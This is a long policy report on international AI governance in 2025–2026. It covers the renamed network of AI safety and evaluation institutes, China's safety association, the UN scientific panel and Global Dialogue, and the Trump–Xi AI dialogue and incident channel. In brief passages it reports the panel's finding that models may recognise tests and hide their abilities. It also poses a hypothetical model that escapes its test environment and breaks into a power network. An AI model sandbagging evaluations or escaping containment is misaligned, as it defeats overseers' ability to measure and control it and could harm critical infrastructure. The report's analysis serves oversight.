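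Britain led the other part, on hacking. Together with Australia and the EU's AI Office, it gave two open models 119 puzzles that required breaking into a system or cracking a code, and varied one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference, unlike in the 2024 reading test. The choice of puzzle set affected the results most. Chance also had a large effect. On 45 of the 79 easier puzzles, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A single run, which is all the fraud tests used, can therefore mislead.

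All three exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether any model was safe to release. They still gave the institutes practice in finding out why their results differ, which a summit declaration cannot provide. The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two, although the hacking test used puzzle software from the American institute.

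### How "safety" left the network's name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) records its launch in San Francisco on 21 November that year by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not separate members at the launch, and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Kenya filled the final place. The United States was the first chair, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

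Two months later Donald Trump became president again and cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The American institute's founding director resigned. Singer and colleagues report that $3.8 million of the promised money was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the administration then largely dismantled. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI kept many of the institute's core functions.

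After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The government attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suits an American administration that dislikes the word "safety", but other governments were moving away from it too. Britain had already renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and when France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned the possibility of losing control of advanced AI.

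The United States stayed in the network through CAISI, which takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its draft guidance on benchmarks became a main source for the network's own. The United States has therefore had a large role in writing the methods, though a smaller role in the joint tests than at the start.

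The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it and report how uncertain the result is. The members could not agree on how much to disclose about a test that reveals a dangerous ability. Publishing the method lets others check the result, but it may also help someone misuse the model.

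Fuller guidance followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. The guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for independent testers. Its lesson from the trouble with Llama is that testers should always grade answers the same way but may prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten network members as at the launch.

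The guidance leaves out most of what bears on severe risks. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of whether a model makes a person better at something dangerous, or how to interpret results. Members plan to turn to agents next. For now, they share a way of measuring but haven't agreed on what score would be too dangerous.

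### China's counterpart

China had no institute to send to San Francisco, although some Chinese experts attended individual meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists three unconfirmed explanations that observers considered: slow bureaucracy, deliberate exclusion by the organisers, or a fear in Beijing that China would set up an institute and then not be invited.

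The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 at an event beside the Paris summit. It brings together eight existing bodies, among them Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. Its public champion is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao is one of its leading experts. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

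Singer and colleagues found that the main job of China's AI safety body was to represent the country abroad. In mid-2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, and its formal relationship to the government was unclear. It did not test models, although several of its members did. These are weaknesses in a partner for joint testing, but a foreign institute could work directly with the members to compare results. Singapore has already worked with one of them, the Beijing Academy, in an exercise to find flaws in AI systems.

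The association has been more active as a host. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai on testing and on mutual recognition of safety standards. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports more than 70 participants, including people from the British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations to the city's AI conference. It names no foreign safety institute among the participants and mentions no agreement.

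CAICT made a more ambitious proposal that month. At a United Nations summit in Geneva run by the ITU, it launched an International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a call for organisations everywhere to pool benchmarks and testing capacity. The venue matters because China has a full say in the ITU but none in the network. The ITU also has a standard for testing these models, which runs from defining requirements to analysing results, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. The network's guidance follows broadly the same sequence. The ITU and the network could develop rival systems, but their methods do not yet look incompatible.

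### Whether to admit China

The network can test Chinese open-weight models without China's permission, as CAISI's evaluations have shown, but it lacks results that Beijing would accept. Chinese officials can easily dismiss a report that a Chinese model is unsafe when it comes from an American agency whose stated aims include countering authoritarian influence. A result that a Chinese laboratory had reproduced with the same prompts and settings would be harder to dismiss. Including China in the exercises so far would also have revealed little sensitive information, because they mostly used public benchmarks and models that anyone could download.

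Opponents can reply that the network's tests will not stay limited to school mathematics. Bucknall and colleagues' warning about secrecy applies to tests for severe risks, which would also show China how to get past a model's safeguards. American law is another obstacle, because the Beijing Academy is on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. China's entry might also lead the United States to leave.

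These objections are stronger against full membership than against a single joint test. The network could invite Chinese laboratories to repeat its language exercise on one Chinese and one American open-weight model, without admitting them to its other meetings. If the scores differed, both sides would learn whether they could trace the cause together, as the first three institutes did. The current US government may refuse even that. Any direct exchange with Beijing on testing would more likely go through the dialogue that the two presidents agreed to in September 2026.

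### Common reports and rival standards for agents

Governments can also compare companies by asking them all the same questions. In 2023 the G7 agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow it, including how they identify risks, test their models and handle incidents. However, the companies are describing their own practices, and no inspector checks the answers.

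An update to the questionnaire came out alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the texts from the leaders' summit at Évian in June did not mention the process. The leaders did discuss sharing information about incidents, which might prove more useful, but the questionnaire seems to have lost its political sponsors. China is not in the G7, so even a revived version would mainly help coordinate the US and its allies.

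Standards for agents could divide the two sides more sharply. For one company's agent to buy something from another's, both need a common way to prove who they act for and what they are allowed to do. Anthropic published a widely used method for connecting agents to tools in 2024, and Washington has promised to help industry write further standards. On 17 July 2026 China's internet regulator and other bodies proposed their own global initiative on trust and interoperability between agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration and other parties proposed Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust*). So far these are only competing proposals. They would lead to fragmentation if agents built to one set of rules could not deal with agents built to the other, and companies that sell in both markets have good reason to prevent that.

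### Whether they mean the same thing by "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that common standards face a deeper problem because the EU, the United States and China use the same words for different things and so only appear to agree. To show this, they measured which words occur with "safety", or the Chinese word *anquan*, within a span of 15 words in official texts from 2023 to 2025.

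Their measure compares how often two words really occur together, p(x,y), with how often they would by chance, p(x)p(y):

score = log[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x)p(y))] ÷ −log p(x,y)

A score of 0 means the words have no connection, and 1 means they always occur together. If two words each appear in 10% of the spans and appear together in 5%, the score is about 0.54.

| Texts | Words most closely tied to "safety" |
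|---|---|
| EU | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) |
| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225) |
| China | stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. The pattern is plausible, but some of it may come from the choice of words and texts. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina explains, so the study compares an English word with a broader Chinese one. The texts also differ in kind. The EU's AI Act is a product law, so it would be expected to discuss health. The second-closest word to *anquan* is "testing", which the institutes are trying to do together.

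Chinese documents on risk also weaken the claim that the two sides are discussing different things. MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction from AI, cites the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued that version in 2026. The first version, from September 2024, already listed the risks that AI could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that humans could lose control of it. The International AI Safety Report covers both risks too. China's list came out four months before the report's first full edition, so the overlap probably reflects a shared debate among experts more than direct borrowing.

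The framework is only guidance, however, and China's binding rules have different priorities. Singer and colleagues say that the safety assessments required by China's 2023 regulation on generative AI are mainly meant to keep out politically sensitive content. Guo and Zhang are therefore largely right about what Chinese law requires of companies, but they go too far in suggesting that the two sides have no shared subject to discuss.

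Governments that use the same terms still have to decide case by case what those terms mean. In the agent test, graders from the network's members could not agree on whether an agent acts safely when it sends a doctor a patient's details without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers decide such cases before the test begins. Chinese and American testers could do the same for a list of tasks without first agreeing on a definition of safety.

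## The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

China is not in the network of safety institutes, but both it and the United States belong to the United Nations. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who report once a year on what researchers know about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and campaigners. China has supported both bodies. The United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote, opposed the appointment of the panel's members six months later, and then sent a White House adviser to the first Dialogue.

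### What the resolution provides for

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the panel to summarising existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends forty of them to the Assembly. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the United Nations. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest.

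The Dialogue's only regular product is a summary by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resolution does not require governments to approve that summary. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can make rules, inspect a company or settle a dispute.

Both bodies must also keep to civilian AI, because the resolution excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes". The panel therefore left autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse out of its first report. The exclusion also covers human control of nuclear weapons, the one AI subject on which the American and Chinese presidents had already made a pledge.

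The Assembly gave the two bodies no budget of their own. UN staff support them "within existing resources", and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The panel's donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. The UN's existing resources are limited. When Secretary-General António Guterres introduced the panel's report, he began by complaining that member states do not always pay their dues in full or on time, according to a UN transcript.

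### The vote on the panel's members

American diplomats did not oppose the AI resolution in August 2025, though they could have. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that they demanded a vote that same morning on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. But CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* reports that the United States came out against the AI effort in a Security Council debate on 24 September, the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch.

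On 12 February 2026 the Assembly considered Guterres's list of forty experts, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. The other 72 members did not vote, apart from Tunisia and Ukraine, which abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. China voted in favour, as did Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

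Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of the panel's members had not been transparent.

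The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate, which does not allow it to regulate AI or recommend that anyone else do so. The complaint about how its members were selected is stronger, because the Assembly voted on the final forty as a single list, although two UN agencies and the UN's technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

The United States' fear of authoritarian influence has some basis in the negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to be able to guide the panel and to have a larger role in nominating its members. Richer countries, including US allies, opposed any channel for such guidance and mostly won. Governments can nominate candidates and comment on the panel's work up to twice a year, but they cannot instruct it.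 The United States voted against the panel despite these limits on government influence.

China negotiates at the United Nations alongside that bloc, which speaks as the "Group of 77 and China". After the February vote, the Chinese representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building (help for poorer countries with training, technology and computing power) as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Beijing gives up little by taking this position, because capacity-building is already WAICO's priority and does not require a Chinese company to test a model or delay its release.

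### What the panel found

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. By comparison, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six or seven years to produce each assessment.

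The panel's main finding is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they act, but by the time it is conclusive they may be too late. AI capabilities are rising quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Tests are also becoming less reliable, because a model may have memorised the answers or may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see results that developers choose to share.

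The panel also reported that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, and that private companies produced 91% of the total. In the panel's view, countries are unequal in their influence over AI as well as their access to it. A country that relies on foreign models and data centres can use AI widely and still have little control over its safeguards or how well it handles local languages.

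The United Nations panel confirms that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing to stop misuse, but it also rates the protection on closed models as insufficient. It does not say which kind is better, and these findings are uncomfortable for both powers.

The panel also acknowledged gaps in the evidence. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel could not say how much AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, or which existing rules work, although it had made an inventory of those rules. It wrote that "fragmentation is not fate", although it found that countries' AI laws sometimes contradict one another and that there are no comparable standards for evaluation.

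### Why the panel made no recommendations

The resolution did not allow the panel to prescribe policy, but the co-chairs also defended this limit on its merits. At the launch, Bengio said that mixing evidence with people's preferences distorts the evidence, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Ressa said the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it made no recommendations. This approach is sensible when two governments distrust each other's motives, because an official in either government can cite a finding without endorsing a policy.

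A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent years describing a problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio replied that policy was the Dialogue's job. Ressa had already told another reporter that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". She overstated what the Dialogue could do, since it had only two days and no agreement to negotiate.

The report also comes closer to giving advice than the co-chairs suggested. It states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help countries that cannot afford to develop AI alone. An American official looking for evidence of overreach could quote the statement about legal incentives.

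### Whether the panel is independent

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel deserved the word "independent" in its name (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026). *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues that readers cannot check for bias, though it does not accuse anyone of it. The panel's preliminary report names the donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions they set, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. It criticises reliance on developers' own tests, yet draws heavily on evidence from developers. It also gives more space to frontier models and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining why, and this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's best-known members. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory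 body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism does not come from people who wanted it to fail.

The panel's report addresses some of these concerns. Panel members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting work for the United Nations University but answer to the panel on content. These rules do not cover private interests or donor influence. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not provide for public access to the disclosures.

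Tucker and colleagues also say it is unclear whether governments can filter what the panel publishes, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summary line by line. This concern is weaker, because the resolution gives governments no right to approve the text, and the panel says it had full discretion over the content.

The panel's treatment of disagreement is a harder problem, because its task includes recording where scientists differ, but it presented a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the members for agreeing on so much so quickly. Ressa described the result as "the minimum we all agree on", with the most contested findings needing the most evidence. That is a good reason to trust the report's contents, but readers cannot tell what the members argued about.

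Britain had asked the members in February to publish their procedures for using evidence and managing differences of opinion. Publishing these, along with the sum each donor gave, would take little effort and would weaken the American complaint about transparency. It probably wouldn't change the American vote, which was based mainly on concerns about sovereignty.

### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

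The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and official attendance counts differ widely. The co-chairs' written summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Just after the meeting, the co-chairs had spoken of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, the Global Network Initiative reports. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reported over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). Some counts may include people attending the two other UN technology meetings in the city that week. All 193 member states could take part, but if the written summary is right, about 30 did not send a delegation.

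The United States took part at working level. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, whose director had led the US delegation to New Delhi in February. Tanner and colleagues report that she emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. According to an observer's notes from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), she also described AI as a transformative new industry. Her message was close to the US message in New Delhi.

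In June, a State Department official said the administration was against global standards but open to some coordination on actual harm, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Washington's decision to send anyone fits that position. It objects to the United Nations making rules for AI but has so far been willing to talk there.

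In his opening speech, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's mandate.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

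- AI could do much for development, provided that countries build the capacity to use it well and weigh its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit.
- Developers and governments should respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the United Nations is a distinctive place to bring them together.

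No government had to sign these observations by the co-chairs, so they do not show that the United States accepts the fourth. The observations omit catastrophic risk and loss of control, both of which the panel had warned of a week earlier. Protecting children looks like the easiest place to start, because the leaders of the G7, which includes the United States, had called in June for a safer digital space for minors.

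### Capacity or safety

That list omits severe risks, which reflects what governments had asked for. Before the meeting, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

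Most governments had shown the same preference in New Delhi, where they cared more about access to AI than about the risks of frontier models. Researchers and campaigners who write to the United Nations about AI are more likely to be worried about what it might do. The respondents were self-selected, so the ranking should not be given too much weight. The results are also grouped by type of respondent, not by country, so they do not show where the United States or China stood.

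The panel's findings suggest that the aims of building capacity and improving safety overlap. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and safeguards tend to be weaker in languages other than English, as the safety institutes' joint test also found. A government that trains its own testers, or shares a regional institute with its neighbours, advances both aims.

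Much of what is called capacity-building, such as Chinese training workshops or American finance for buyers of American systems, does little for safety and puts no limits on Chinese or American developers. An agenda that put safety first would eventually require such limits, which may be one reason neither country has pressed for it at the United Nations.

### A bridge between the powers or a forum for everyone else

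The case that the United Nations can bring the two powers together rests mainly on the panel. The United States and China each have two members on it, the most the resolution allows, and these four members helped produce a single account of the evidence. In the same year, the American government declined to back the International AI Safety Report. Ressa said differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. But the members agreed as individuals, and neither government has to accept what its nationals wrote.

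Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the Dialogue will mostly serve countries other than the United States and China. It cannot bind those two or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO, but it can help the other countries connect their rules. The "Dialogue of Dialogues" proposed in Geneva would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator, so that smaller groups of countries could move ahead on subjects such as watermarking or deepfakes.

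Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would keep their own laws but share basic terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in several languages. A small company could then show that it complied in several countries without paying for a new certificate in each. That would be a common standard, the third of the five levels of coordination.

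The record so far supports Chatham House's view. The test for a UN-centred order was whether the two powers would accept obligations from either UN body, and neither has. Their presidents set up their own AI dialogue and incident channel outside the UN. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving open-weight models. One speaker thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions.

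Still, an arrangement among other countries could affect the two powers indirectly. If several dozen governments required the same incident report, American and Chinese companies that sold AI there would have to record accidents in the same terms, whatever their own governments thought of the United Nations. The two powers would then have comparable data without negotiating for it. This would work only if the countries enforced the requirement, but many have few technical staff and depend on those companies.

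### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The panel is due to present its first comprehensive report there. Before then, it plans shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work.

The co-chairs will have a harder task than in Geneva because the resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result would be the first Dialogue text that governments have negotiated. If the United States objects, the others will have to either weaken the text enough for Washington to accept or adopt it without the country that has most of the world's AI computing power.

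The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues place that review also in May, but the resolution assigns it to the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, but the resolution sets no date for a Dialogue after New York. A new Secretary-General will have taken office before the review. Chatham House points out that the Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue alone, but the next one may care about it less than Guterres does.

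## The Trump–Xi talks on AI in 2026

The two United Nations bodies on AI cannot address military uses, and neither can bind the United States or China. The two governments have instead dealt with each other directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up an incident channel, through which each government can warn the other of a serious AI event. These agreements are the best evidence so far that the rivalry can produce coordination. But by early December there was no public evidence that the channel was working, and one American official's account was the only evidence for the agreement that might matter most, on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

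### Two precedents from 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their industry and asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. The delegations did not meet again before Biden left office.

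The next attempt was much narrower and went better. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, both governments affirmed in their published accounts "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

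The statement probably changed little in practice, since neither country was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision. It is still useful because both governments published the same commitment, so either can hold the other to it. Several of the 2026 announcements do not meet even this low standard.

### What each government said about the meetings

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
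|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | The fact sheet does not mention AI | The presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September (ministers) | Washington proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security | The two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
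| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump spoke of guardrails, and Bessent of humans in military decisions | Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control |

The White House fact sheet on Trump's visit to Beijing, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and Iran, but not the agreement to hold a dialogue on AI. Only China announced that agreement, four days after the visit, when a foreign ministry spokesman answered a question about it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports his answer, which gave no date, agenda or participants. Chow could still find few details in July (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

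Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had himself described the purpose of the talks, so the American silence does not mean that China invented the agreement. The White House may have preferred to advertise aircraft sales. It also had a political reason to keep quiet about AI. Shortly before the summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

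In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". She wrote that Washington was advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. On AI, however, only Beijing advertised the deal.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, with the American trade representative also present, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This was the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the part on AI the first AI dialogue under that mechanism. This explains why both governments later promised a "next" exchange.

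Five days later the presidents approved the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side, and they are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral" channel for incidents. This meets the Lima standard. But AI was not the centrepiece of the visit for Beijing. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight, after cooperation against drugs and before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

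The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Neither the Chinese text nor the Chinese account of the November meeting uses the term. For now the difference is mostly one of wording, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. It could become a problem if a later administration returned to the older meaning, a system far more capable than people. An American official could then argue that a fault in an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and needed no warning, while the Chinese text would still cover it.

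The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Kratsios wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). An incident channel is compatible with both positions because it requires no rules for other countries, but a common safety standard would force the two governments to decide whether it should apply globally.

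Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the same day he opposed global AI regulation, which he thought could hold back innovation.

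Wanting guardrails with one rival is consistent with rejecting rules for everybody. It was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls. But nobody has published what the guardrails are. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It presents this as Xi's proposal. The same account reports a joint agreement on an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so the omission of one on AI was probably deliberate.

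### Whether the November session took place

Both governments had promised another exchange in or by November. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private group in New York, that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". China's published summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject.

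A week later the governments still had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December there was no public record of a separate session. The officials may have met privately, but more probably the governments regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue.

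If so, they kept the promise only formally. Two presidents can endorse comparing safety tests, but they can't do the work themselves. Even the three friendly safety institutes that tested Llama needed weekly meetings. No similar work between Washington and Beijing is known to have begun.

In the narrow-bargain scenario, exchanges like these would take place alongside continued chip controls. The controls have continued, but so far the two governments have announced the exchanges without visibly carrying them out.

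### What a working incident channel needs

Suppose a model in training at an American company gets out of its test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers that looks like an attack by the American government, and they have minutes or hours to decide how to respond. Washington could help most by telling them that the model is American, that nobody ordered the attack, and what is being done to stop it.

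That message has to pass through several stages, and the channel fails if any one of them fails. The company must notice what its model has done and tell its own government. An official must decide that the event is serious enough to report, find the right person in Beijing and describe the event without giving away secrets. Somebody in Beijing must then read the message, believe it and reply.

Later nuclear agreements are a better model than the 1963 hotline, which carried messages between leaders but did not oblige them to report anything. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Governments took only five months to conclude the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States and China both belong. The table compares the convention and a related American–Soviet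 agreement with what Washington and Beijing had made public about AI.

| Need | How nuclear agreements meet it | The AI channel by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open dedicated centres for exchanging notifications | No office named on either side |
| Alert threshold | A release of radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state | An American proposal to cover threats to national security, but no agreed definition |
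| Duty to answer | A state must respond promptly to an affected state's questions, as far as practicable | Nothing public |
| Protection of secrets | A state can supply information in confidence, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary | Nothing public |

Both presidents have decided to have a channel, and Bessent wants each government to use it to notify the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date and no details of how either side would handle an alert. Governments took five months after Chernobyl to produce a treaty that lists what a notification must contain, but in the five months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the United States and China produced only a one-sentence statement of purpose. That is an acceptable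 start for two rivals, but nearly all of the practical work remains.

The threshold for reporting an incident is the hardest part to settle. If it is too low, officials will receive so many reports of minor faults that they stop reading them carefully, and if it is too high, the line will go unused until relations are already in crisis. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Christopher LaRoche makes the same complaint in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to a summary by EconoTimes, and warns that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

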